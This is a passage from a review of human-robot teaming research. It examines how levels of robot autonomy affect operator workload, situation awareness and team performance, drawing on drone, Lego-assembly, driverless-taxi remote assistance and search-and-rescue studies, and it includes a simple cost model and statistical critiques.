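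Including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out in the busier session by between 36% and 67%. Any waiting lowers the estimate, so only the size of the drop is informative. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which suggests that automation helped, but even there missed problems reduced the estimated fan-out by over a third.

The suggestions for avoiding busy periods backfired. Participants who received them became so absorbed in the added task of perfecting the schedule that they missed problems elsewhere. In the busier session, their drones spent significantly longer with unnoticed problems than the drones of participants who only had to veto the computer's actions. With three people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have produced much of this difference. Everyone had exactly four drones, so the experiment did not test whether people could handle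 the numbers of drones that the formula gave.

### One person and four drones

A larger experiment held the number of drones at four and measured how people felt as well as how they performed. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 41 people who searched a simulated desert for soldiers. The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets in every condition. The conditions differed in who decided whether a target was friendly, enemy or neutral:

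- Manual: the participant classified each target without help.
- Advice: the drone suggested a classification, and the participant still had to select one.
- Consent: the drone selected a classification, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- Veto: the drone classified the target and filed it as solved, and the participant could review and change the result.

The veto condition corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, rather than level 6 as its name suggests, because the drones did not wait to see whether the participant objected. Each mission lasted five minutes. At the end, the participant had to choose the one enemy-free route for a supply convoy. The drones missed two targets per mission and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two. Participants knew that the drones were right only about 90% of the time.

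| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress (distress score) | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Workload and stress were significantly lower, and target identification significantly better, in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. None of the three measures differed significantly between manual and advice, or between consent and veto. Workload and stress therefore fell in one step, when the drones began to fill in the answer. Some of the gain in accuracy would have come from the drones' labels, which were about 92% correct and stayed in place unless someone changed them.

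Advice saved almost no work, although the drone's suggestions were as accurate as its selections in the consent condition. Participants said they still had to examine the picture and choose a category. They also rated advice as significantly less effective than consent or no help. A person who receives only suggestions still has to make the original decision, and has another opinion to consider.

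Moving from consent to veto removed the need to confirm each target, but workload fell by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants left a larger share of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy rose. This share was highest in the veto condition, where participants also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues do not report significance tests for these errors or for route choice, and the differences in route choice come from only seven mistakes.

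Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people became complacent in the veto condition. If so, the workload score was low partly because people had stopped checking the drones' work. It would also have been low if the drones had made no mistakes, because there would have been nothing to repair. Some participants disliked only reviewing what the drone had already decided. Rebensky and colleagues think that having responsibility without control may explain why stress was slightly higher than in the consent condition, although that difference was not significant either.

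Participants' ratings of trust did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers also counted how often people took photographs themselves instead of relying on the drones, as a sign of distrust. People did this most in the advice condition, but the combined test of both measures narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so this is weak evidence of a difference. The count is also ambiguous, because people with more free time can take more photographs. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded six people with unusual trust ratings or photograph counts, which may have removed some of the differences they were looking for.

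Ratings of how well the team coordinated hardly varied, from 3.2 to 3.4 out of 4. In each condition, 10% to 20% of participants skipped that question, possibly because they didn't see the drones as teammates. The drones never explained their classifications, so the experiment cannot show whether reading explanations would have used up the time saved.

### When the robot takes the lead

In the drone experiment, greater drone autonomy left fewer decisions to a person who had too many. But a robot can also make decisions without reducing the person's work. *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 20 people who worked with a two-armed robot to fill boards with pink and brown tiles. Each partner had a row of six slots, and the tiles facing each other had to match. Before placing a tile, the participant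 counted the T-shaped marks on its back.

When the participant led, they decided which slot to fill next, and the robot placed a matching tile opposite. When the robot led, it chose the slot and the colour, and the participant had to match them. In a fast version the robot worked one tile ahead, and in a slow version it waited for the participant. Participants had 90 seconds per board throughout, so they could not reduce their workload by finishing fewer boards.

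Participants reported lower workload when they led than when the fast robot did. The difference was significant for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and strongest for mental demand (p < 0.001). They also worked slightly faster when they led, at 6.8 seconds per tile instead of 7.5. They placed the same number of tiles either way, so physical demand should not have changed, and some of these ratings may reflect a general impression that leading was easier.

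Monitoring may explain part of this result. Participants who led could ignore the robot because marks on the board showed the colour for each slot, while those who followed had to check every tile the robot chose. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of being in control from the burden of monitoring. But a robot that decides the order of work often both reduces the person's control and gives them more to monitor, and here it saved them no work.

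The robot's pace also affected workload. Mental demand and time pressure were significantly lower with the slow robot than with the fast one, although both versions made the same decisions. Participants were slightly slower with the slow robot, taking 8.5 seconds per tile. People can therefore have different workloads with two equally autonomous robots because one gives them more time.

Other experiments have favoured robots that take more initiative. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that in studies by Gombolay and colleagues (2015) and Schulz and colleagues (2017), the robot's initiative brought clear advantages, such as finishing sooner or needing less rescheduling. The results are compatible if people accept less control when it saves them enough work.

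In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) use intermediate levels of autonomy to keep the operator involved and aware of the situation. They manage workload by passing control back and forth between the human and the machine, rather than by relying on a high level of autonomy.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless cars operate at much higher ratios of machines to people than any of these experiments. In the studies that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed in 2008, operators controlled one to 12 simulated aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's driverless taxi service had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 17, 2026, or about 43 cars per assistant.

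The assistants do not supervise the cars, so this ratio is not a fan-out of 43. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, and any available assistant with the right training can answer, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car stays in control of its driving and can reject the advice. The assistant then takes the next request, which can come from any car. Some of the 3,000 cars will also have been parked or charging at any moment.

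Assistant time per ride is a better indication of how much human attention the cars need. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride, including any time spent waiting for requests. A remote driver would be occupied for the whole trip, so autonomy has removed most of the steering and continuous monitoring that a person would otherwise do.

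The ratio doesn't measure how hard the assistants work. They might spend most of the shift waiting or answer one request after another, depending on how often requests arrive and how long each takes. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their vehicles request help, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In its letter to the senator, Waymo also withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, so 43 may not be the number it uses to plan shifts.

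Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. The cars therefore depend on fewer answers, but an assistant may already have spent several seconds studying the scene by the time a car resolves its own request. The next request can come from any car in the fleet, so the assistant has to understand a new situation almost every time. Olsen and Goodrich expected this kind of catching up to limit fan-out, and it makes up much of the remaining work.

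Vehicles also need different kinds of help as they improve. Motional, another driverless-car company, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. It attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Because these figures are shares, they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. They suggest that an assistant who once dealt mainly with blocked lanes now has a more varied job.

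Several companies take precautions against overload and fatigue. Zoox, which runs driverless taxis, monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. May Mobility gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts with breaks and has a procedure for staff to report fatigue and take time off. None of these companies published workload scores, so outsiders cannot judge whether these arrangements are enough.

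Remote assistants can also make mistakes. A federal investigation cited by the senator's office found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the car did not.

Other people do much of the repair work. Waymo has a specialist team, included in the 70, that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Motional may send staff to the scene when nobody can resolve a problem remotely. Mechanics and cleaners prepare the cars for service. If a company halved its remote staff by sending more people out to stranded cars, its ratio of cars to assistants would double even if the total human work stayed the same.

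## Does more robot autonomy make the team harder to follow?

People who give a robot every order know what it should be doing, but when the robot chooses for itself, they have to find out some other way. Players in Blocks World felt less aware of the agent as its autonomy rose, though Johnson and colleagues did not test what the players actually knew.

### Three kinds of opacity

People can lose track of an agent when they cannot see what it is doing, do not understand why, or cannot predict what it will do next. Alonso and de la Puente found that researchers often define transparency as the opposite of all three.

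Handing over a single decision can cause all of these problems. Suppose the technician lets the parts robot choose which storeroom to search. The technician no longer names the room, and so needs to see the robot or hear from it to know where it is. The reasons for its movements are also less obvious. A robot heading for the far storeroom might be lost, looking for a gearbox or avoiding a blocked corridor. To predict where it will go next, the technician has to know how it chooses rooms and what information it has, such as which rooms it has already searched.

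The problems can also occur separately. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots. One, who made aircraft parts, could see that a robot was standing still but thought it had broken down when it was planning. Another worked with an apple-picking robot whose arm sometimes took a strange path because the software calculated eight ways to reach the apple and picked one at random. Someone who knew this could explain the path afterwards but couldn't have predicted it.

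### Testing what people know

*Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) directly tested what people knew about their team. The 20 participants were aged 18 to 25 and recruited from a university. Each worked in a laboratory with a human assistant, played by an experimenter, and a PR2, which is a wheeled robot with two arms. The team fetched kits of Lego parts and built them. The robot could only fetch, while the two people could do both. Two kits were already in place, which left 14 fetching and building tasks.

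Each participant worked under one of three arrangements:

- Manual: the participant assigned every task.
- Shared: the participant chose their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- Robot decides: the robot assigned every task.

The robot's scheduling software ordered the tasks in all three conditions, so even the manual group did not control the whole plan. Participants then had three minutes to study the finished schedule. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped the team and gave the participant an unannounced SAGAT test, which ended the experiment. Participants answered questions about what each team member was doing, had just done, had done so far and would do later.

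Gombolay and colleagues scored each answer by counting the wrong tasks a participant named and the correct tasks they missed. If R is the set of tasks in the participant's answer for one team member and C is the correct set, then:

Score = |R \ C| + |C \ R|

The first term counts tasks that are in the answer but not in the correct set, and the second counts the reverse. The team's score is the sum for its three members, so zero is perfect. In this example from the paper, the team's score is 6:

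| Team member | Correct tasks | Participant's answer | Wrong tasks named | Correct tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Fetch B, build C1 | Fetch B, build A | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant | Fetch C1, build A | Fetch C1, build D, build G | 2 | 1 |
| Robot | None | Fetch E | 1 | 0 |

Someone who names the wrong task for a busy teammate loses two points, one for the wrong task and one for the task they missed, but only one point if they leave the answer blank. The score therefore depends partly on how willing people are to guess.

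| Average errors about | Manual | Shared | Robot decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current actions | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| All past actions | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

When the robot made all the assignments, participants typically got about one of the three team members' current tasks wrong. They made significantly more errors than the shared group (p < 0.014), but the manual group did not differ reliably from either. For past actions, only the manual group and the group whose robot decided everything differed significantly. The p-value was 0.0158, just below the threshold of 0.0167 that Gombolay and colleagues used because they were making three comparisons.

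Awareness was worst when the robot had full authority, but it did not fall steadily as the robot gained authority. People who shared authority with the robot made the fewest errors about the present, perhaps because choosing their own tasks kept them involved. Their errors about the past were closer to those of the people whose robot decided everything, but these varied so much between individuals that the average is not very informative. Each group had only about seven people.

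Gombolay and colleagues report no significant differences in what participants knew about the task each team member had just finished or about the future schedule. Participants had already seen the plan and only had to remember it, so the experiment was not a hard test of prediction. A robot that changed its plan as it worked could be much harder to predict.

Participants also rated how aware they felt. The manual group were more confident about current and past actions than the other groups. Yet they made slightly more errors about current actions than the shared group, although that difference could be due to chance. People may feel that they know what is going on because they made the plan. The difference in confidence about current actions is also fairly uncertain (p < 0.018), since Gombolay and colleagues ran several such tests without correcting for their number. Still, a possible mismatch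 between confidence and accuracy is a reason for caution about the Blocks World rankings.

Another weakness of Blocks World is that the more autonomous agent also reported less often. Gombolay and colleagues' experiment helps address this, because participants worked in the same room as their teammates and studied the schedule for three minutes regardless of who had made it. They still knew less when the robot had made all the assignments, so people can lose track of an agent even when it doesn't withhold information.

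Endsley found something similar in a navigation experiment in which an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, took over part of the work. People's awareness fell, most likely because they were passively taking in the system's answer instead of actively working out their own. However, Gombolay and colleagues' manual group may also have known more because they spent longer on the schedule. They had the same three minutes of review as everyone else, but they had already spent time assigning the tasks, which took people about three minutes in the researchers' earlier work. Giving the other groups extra time to study the plan would show how much this mattered.

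A single test can't show how awareness changes during a job, and newer experiments test people more often. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes an experiment with 66 people in which a simulation paused five times per run for SAGAT questions about each robot vehicle. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) describes three pauses, with separate questions about a robot's position, motion and intended destination. Questions like these could show which kind of opacity increases with autonomy, but these two studies compared types of training and display instead of levels of autonomy.

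Repeated questions can teach participants what to watch for. Still, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found that SAGAT has some of the most extensive evidence of validity among measures of awareness.

### What people were missing in the field

In *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) observed people working with a remote exploration rover to study *grounding*, the process of reaching an accurate, shared understanding of the robot's context, plans and actions. People mainly lacked information about the rover's surroundings and circumstances when it had little autonomy, but struggled to understand why it made its decisions when it had more.

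More autonomy therefore changed which things people did not know, and perhaps also how much they did not know. This also means that people can be poorly informed about a robot they control closely. One of Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees misjudged depth on the screen while steering a robot to open a door in a mock nuclear accident site, and made several unhelpful movements despite knowing exactly what the robot was supposed to do and why.

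Stubbs and colleagues observed real work, which makes their findings more realistic than those from a short laboratory task. But they did not randomly assign people to different levels of autonomy, so changes in the rover's work or its users' experience could explain some of the shift.

### How much does a person need to know?

Losing awareness does not always make a team perform worse. Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors combined 678 results from 77 papers on awareness and performance, mostly from outside robotics, and found an average correlation of 0.26. At that correlation, differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, perhaps because some tasks require much more awareness than others. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, describes the association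 as moderately positive.

In their study of robot teams, Senaratne and colleagues distinguish the awareness a person has from the awareness the work requires at that moment, and argue that only the gap between them is a problem. All 16 interviewees agreed that the requirement changes during a job. Fourteen said it depends on how critical or difficult the task is, and nine mentioned danger to the robot or to things and people around it. People who had done both search-and-rescue exercises and fruit inspection said they had to know more in the rescue exercises, where delays mattered more. Several also said they needed less awareness later in a mission because they had learned what to expect.

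Eight interviewees said they needed more awareness overall when they had more robots. However, some added that nobody could follow several robots in detail, so they aimed for a general picture of the mission.

Autonomy usually reduced the amount that people needed to know. If a robot can handle rough ground by itself, for example, its operator has less reason to study the terrain. But the two people who had worked with a robot that could change its own level of autonomy sometimes needed to know more, because they had to notice each change and judge whether it was sensible. One said that when they disagreed with the robot's choice, they had to "fight for control" by switching back and forth. Autonomy does the most harm in a case like this, because people need to know more just as the robot's decisions become harder to follow.

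Gombolay and colleagues tested participants' knowledge without measuring how much the task required. A participant who only had to build the next kit could probably manage without remembering which kit the assistant had fetched two minutes earlier. The extra errors about past actions might therefore have done little harm unless the participant had to reorganise the work.

The interviewees' unanimity is weak evidence. The interviewers explained situation awareness to them and asked how the required level fluctuates, which assumes that it does. Fourteen of the 16 also worked in robotics research or engineering, and may understand robots better than most operators do. The incidents they described are more informative, because they show what people did not know and what went wrong.

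### When opacity does harm

Coordination suffers when people don't know where a robot is or where it will go next. One operator, distracted by activity on another screen, was late to help two robots that were trying to pass each other in a narrow tunnel. The blocked doorways in Blocks World were a similar problem. In both cases, people mainly needed to know the robots' positions and next moves, and could have managed without detailed reasons for them.

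Knowing a robot's reasons matters more when someone has to decide whether to intervene, because opacity can make people intervene too often as well as too late. In one search-and-rescue exercise, an operator thought a robot was climbing a rocky slope too slowly, but could not judge the terrain from the interface. The operator took control and forced the robot upwards, and it rolled over and broke the drone on its back. People who worked with the apple-picking robot also stopped it when they expected a collision, and later realised that it could have carried on in perhaps 30% of those cases.

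A person who takes over a robot's work needs to know the most, including what the robot has finished and what remains. In the navigation experiment, people with low awareness took longer to make decisions after the expert system failed. Similarly, Gombolay and colleagues report that in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), more automation improved performance while it worked, but people performed much worse when it failed. Gombolay and colleagues also asked their own participants who would do the remaining tasks if the robot became unavailable. This question was the closest their test came to a real takeover, but they published no result for it.

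They recommend that people keep the main authority over the schedule if they are likely to need to change it, or if poor awareness could have serious consequences. Otherwise they recommend letting the robot decide, since their earlier work found robot scheduling more efficient and more popular. Their awareness results support the warning about full robot authority, but the experiment ended before anyone had to repair a schedule.

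People may slow a robot down to keep up with it, so they can lose time even when nothing goes wrong. One interviewee, an artist who lacked enough awareness of a large sculpting robot, ran it at 25% speed. Another slowed an apple-picking robot when its arm came close to the branches, to have more time to decide whether to stop it.

Much of what people don't know about a robot is harmless. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that pilots do not need to know the engineering details of an automated flight system, only how it interacts with its environment. A technician can likewise ignore which motor turns a robot's wheels, and perhaps even the robot's route if nobody else uses the corridor. Trying to follow everything can be a mistake. Some interviewees said that people who trusted robots too little watched them unnecessarily and lost sight of the wider mission,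 although the researchers collected no specific incident in which too much awareness caused harm.

A robot may need no attention for an hour and then suddenly need help. If the operator hasn't been following it, whether that matters depends on how long they have to catch up. The aircraft-parts robot waited for human input, so its co-worker usually had enough time. A drone operator had much less time when the drone lost track of its position in the air, and intervened late because they took a while to realise what had happened.

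## Does team performance peak before full autonomy?

More autonomy usually reduces the work of managing an agent and makes the agent harder to follow. Whether a team performs best at a middle level of autonomy depends on how quickly these two effects change as autonomy rises. Johnson and colleagues predicted a peak in the middle, but completion times in Blocks World varied too much to confirm it.

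### A simple model of the two costs

A small model shows what a middle peak requires. It is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let *a* be the parts robot's level of autonomy, from 0 (the technician decides everything) to 1 (the robot decides everything), and let L be the minutes the team loses on each job:

L(a) = 40(1 − a) + c·a²

The first part is the management burden, which falls steadily from 40 minutes to zero as the robot takes over decisions. The second part is the time lost to opacity, for example when the technician walks to a storeroom for a part that the robot already has. c grows with interdependence, because not knowing what the robot is doing wastes more time when the technician's work depends on the robot's.

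| Autonomy (a) | Minutes lost to management | Total loss if c = 20 | Total loss if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 31.25 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 21.25 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

When c is 20, the total keeps falling as autonomy increases, so full autonomy is best. When c is 40, the team loses the least time at a = 0.5, and it loses as much time with a fully autonomous robot as with one that decides nothing.

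The best level of autonomy is the point where a small increase saves as much time as it adds. The saving is always 40 minutes per unit of autonomy, while the added time is 2ca minutes per unit, so the two are equal at a = 20/c. If c is below 20, 20/c is above 1, so full autonomy is best. If c is 80, the best level is 0.25.

The middle peak depends on the square in the second term. Suppose the opacity cost rose in a straight line instead:

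L(a) = 40(1 − a) + c·a = 40 + (c − 40)·a

Each increase in autonomy then changes the loss by the same amount. If c is below 40, every increase helps and full autonomy is best. If c is above 40, every increase hurts and the robot should decide nothing. At exactly 40, all levels are equally good. So if the management burden falls steadily, performance peaks in the middle only if the opacity cost accelerates, with each new decision the robot takes over causing more confusion than the last. The c = 20 column shows that acceleration alone isn't enough. The confusion added by each new decision must also exceed the burden it removes before autonomy is complete. A burden that falls fast at first and slowly later would have the same effect as an accelerating opacity cost.

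Two experiments with small samples show some signs that errors rise faster as autonomy nears its maximum. In Blocks World, coordination errors were concentrated in the most autonomous condition. In the 2017 awareness test by Gombolay and colleagues, people made many more errors about current actions when the robot assigned every task, but not when they and the robot assigned tasks together.

The model also suggests that a peak would be hard to find, because the loss changes little near its lowest point. With c = 40, a team that picks 0.75 instead of 0.5 loses only 2.5 more minutes. With c = 20, performance levels off near full autonomy but never gets worse. Target identification in Rebensky and colleagues' drone experiment levelled off in roughly this way.

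### What happens when the automation fails

The model assumes that the robot does its job. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested people both while automation worked and after it failed. Thirty people ran a simulated control task, dividing the work with a computer in various ways. The experimenters split the work into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. For the parts robot, generating options would mean listing the rooms worth searching, selecting would mean choosing one, and implementing would mean driving there.

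Automation improved people's performance most when it took over carrying out actions, but only while it worked. After it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. The level of autonomy that works best in normal operation can therefore be a poor choice when the automation fails.

Even rare failures can greatly lower the best level of autonomy in the model. Suppose c is 20 when the robot works, but on one job in ten it breaks down and the technician needs another 200a² minutes to work out what it has done and fix the problem. Averaged over all jobs, that adds 20a² minutes per job, so c rises to 40 and the best level falls from 1 to 0.5. Full autonomy is still faster than 0.5 on the nine jobs where nothing goes wrong. An experimenter whose robot never fails would see only jobs like those nine and recommend full autonomy. The Blocks World agent never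 made a mistake, so that experiment did not include the time people spend recovering from failures.

Endsley and Kaber also found that when the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly, so a single curve can't describe these results. Awareness may have improved because leaving the decision to the computer gave people more attention for following the situation.

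Teams also performed significantly worse when a person and a computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, mention a similar finding by Barnes and colleagues, whose operators did worse with semi-autonomous ground vehicles than when they drove the vehicles by remote control. Designers therefore have to consider which decisions to hand over, as well as how many.

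The 1999 experiment used a simulated control task rather than a physical robot, and today's agents fail in different ways. But people still have to work out what is happening before they can take over from an agent.

### When teammates depend on each other

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson and colleagues argue that designers should plan a robot's autonomy around interdependence. Changing what one teammate does also changes what the others need from it. Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but the person now also needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

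They list three things a design has to support. *Observability* means that teammates can see the relevant parts of one another's status and knowledge, such as what the robot is carrying. *Predictability* means that teammates can rely on one another's actions when planning their own work. *Directability* means that the technician can redirect the robot and the robot can influence the technician, for instance by warning that a corridor is blocked.

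The designer works out how much of each a team needs by going through the task step by step and recording who could perform each step, how reliably, and who could help. For example, a robot may avoid obstacles well but sometimes be unable to tell whether it can drive over one. The operator then has to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask before going on, and the operator's answer has to change what the robot does. Johnson and colleagues aim for enough support, not the maximum, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

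In the model, this support lowers c without lowering autonomy. If it lowers c far enough, a highly autonomous robot may be the best teammate even when people and robot depend heavily on each other. This implies that any peak an experiment finds is partly a result of the interface. The results of Verhagen and colleagues' virtual search task fit the assumption that interdependence raises c.

### Evidence from a robot competition

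Johnson and colleagues used their method in the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The three tasks were to walk over rough ground, to drive a car, and to connect a hose to a spigot and turn a valve. Each team had five 30-minute attempts at each task, with a delay of at least half a second on the connection. DARPA limited how much data teams could send, to encourage them to make their robots autonomous. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for sending more data so that the operator could stay involved. It came first with 52 of 60 points, ahead of teams with 39 and 34.

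The most useful evidence comes from an attempt to automate part of the hose task. The robot replayed a recorded script of the movements for grasping and lifting the hose, but this failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either.

The second version played one step at a time and showed the operator each movement in advance. That made the robot easier to observe and predict. But if a step went wrong, the operator still had to abandon the script and make a new one. In the third version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

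Over the five hose attempts in the competition, the team ran about 50 scripts, half of which needed no intervention. Eight failed to do what the team wanted, and the operator recovered each time. The operator could also fall back on controlling single joints of the arm. Single-joint control accounted for only 1% of arm commands, but according to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five attempts without it.

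This history suggests that the operator needed to be able to change the robot's next move as well as see it. The Blocks World experiment could not separate those two needs. However, the developers were improving their own system under a deadline and made other changes too. They also published detailed counts only for the hose task.

The ranking itself is weak evidence for coactive design, because it compares whole teams with different programmers, software and amounts of practice. Johnson and colleagues say they put a lot of effort into reliable walking, since the delay meant the operator could do little to help the robot balance. Their robot fell 12 times, while seven of the other eight teams in the published results had 16 to 29 falls. Better walking may therefore explain part of the lead, but not necessarily all of it, because the second-placed team also had 12 falls and scored 13 points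 fewer.

Nobody measured how autonomous the rival robots were, either. Gombolay and colleagues cite Robin Murphy's analysis of the DARPA Robotics Challenge trials, which found that most teams had a supervisor approve a few actions at a time and went back to manual control when the autonomy failed. If the teams in the virtual contest worked similarly, the winner's partial autonomy would not explain why it won. A better test would have the same operators use the same robot both with scripts they could interrupt and with scripts they could not.

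### Letting the robot plan for everyone

The strongest case for full autonomy comes from a 2015 experiment by Gombolay and colleagues. It used much the same team, Lego task and three arrangements as their later awareness test. The team built eight kits, and each of the 24 participants worked under all three arrangements, with the order balanced across participants.

| Average time in seconds | Manual | Shared | Robot decides |
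|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning and scheduling tasks | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Assembly | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Both together | 897 | 672 | 550 |

The team was fastest when the robot decided everything, finishing almost six minutes sooner than under the manual arrangement, so performance did not peak before full autonomy. More than four-fifths of that gain came from planning, which took the robot 30 seconds every time. People planned only once under each arrangement, so they might have become quicker with more practice.

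The gain in assembly time is less certain. The three arrangements differed overall (p = 0.03), and Gombolay and colleagues report p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 when comparing the robot's plans with the shared and manual ones. Those values match one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.04, neither of which would pass the stricter threshold of 0.0167 that the group used for three comparisons in 2017. Teams finished their third assembly about 66 seconds faster than their first, so practice mattered as much as who made the plan. The researchers balanced the order of the arrangements, so practice should not have favoured any of them.

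People may have made slower plans because they took on too much themselves. They gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them. The scheduling problem was also difficult. Only one worker could use each inspection station at a time, the team had to build every kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and one kit had to be complete before anyone fetched another. A computer can compare many such schedules in seconds. Experienced planners might have done better than these participants. Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which veteran operators' rules of thumb sometimes beat optimization software.

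Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like sharing control best and having none least. One participant said that planning for three workers had been "a headache". But another wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let people override it.

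A second experiment replaced the robot with a person who pretended to make the schedule. Giving this partner more authority also saved planning time, but it changed participants' opinions much less. Their answers differed significantly between the arrangements on only two of the 21 questions asked after each round. People's readiness to give up control in the first experiment may therefore have depended partly on their partner being a robot, for instance because a robot that could plan seemed more useful than one that only fetched things.

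Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. Their evidence comes from one 90-minute session with students and young professionals who had no reason to fear that a robot would take their job. Someone who did the same work every day might care more about choosing their tasks. The experiment also did not test what would happen if the robot failed.

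### Why Blocks World players wanted to keep some control

"Full autonomy" meant different things in the Blocks World experiment and in Gombolay and colleagues' experiment. Blocks World players preferred an agent that chose which rooms to search but left the overall plan to them, whereas Gombolay and colleagues' participants preferred to give up even the choice of their own tasks.

In Blocks World, the most autonomous agent planned only its own work. The human planned separately, and nothing prevented the two plans from conflicting. In the Lego task, the most autonomous robot planned for the whole team, so it coordinated the workers as well as making decisions. Because it assigned the participant's tasks, it had information about what the participant would do next, whereas the Blocks World agent could not find out which block its teammate was carrying.

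The Lego workers also received the information they needed. The scheduling software messaged each worker when it was time to start the next task, and workers sent messages back when they started or finished. This was true under all three arrangements, so the robot did not report less as it gained authority. The workers also shared a laboratory with their teammates, while Blocks World players had much less information.

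The work people gave up also differed. Choosing a block or a room is quick, and players may have enjoyed the planning, whereas dividing 16 fetching and building jobs among three workers took participants over five minutes. In the model's terms, the Lego task imposed a large burden that delegation could remove, and the messages kept c low even though the workers depended on one another. A technician might reasonably let software schedule a whole workshop but not want a robot that moves between storerooms without reporting where it is going.

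Neither experiment isolates these explanations. An experimenter could test how much the messages matter by running the Lego task with the robot's plan but without the messages. If workers then collided at the stations or waited for kits that were already there, the messages would explain at least part of the advantage of full autonomy.

### Replacing a human navigator with a robot

In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) studied a search-and-rescue team with two human participants and a navigator. The mission commander led the team and recorded victims, while the safety officer watched for dangerous gas. They searched a virtual building for three minutes at a time. The navigator was either a researcher posing as a participant or a virtual robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. Both navigators gave the same directions, and only when asked.

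Commanders trusted the robot significantly less than the human navigator (p = 0.01), although both gave the same help. Safety officers, who had less to do with the navigator, showed no significant difference in trust. Teams also stood still longer to discuss what to do, averaging 6.2 seconds with the robot and 1.0 with the human. Neither participant's rating of mental effort changed significantly. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human navigator and 4.21 with the robot, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

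The result does not show that the teams did equally well, although Spenceley and Mehta describe their performance as comparable. The p-value is not the probability that the choice of navigator had no effect. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 0.25 fewer victims found with the human navigator to 1.27 more. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, but also with teams finding about a quarter fewer victims when the navigator was a robot.

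To show that two kinds of team perform equally well, researchers have to decide the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If they chose half a victim per search, the whole plausible range for the difference would have to lie between half a victim fewer and half a victim more. This experiment had only 21 or 22 teams (the paper gives both numbers), and it would have needed roughly 90 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a victim. The workload result needs the same caution, especially because it comes from a single seven-point question about mental effort.

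The significant results are uncertain as well. Spenceley and Mehta ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two might have reached significance by chance. They also can't rule out that some participants guessed that a person was controlling the robot.

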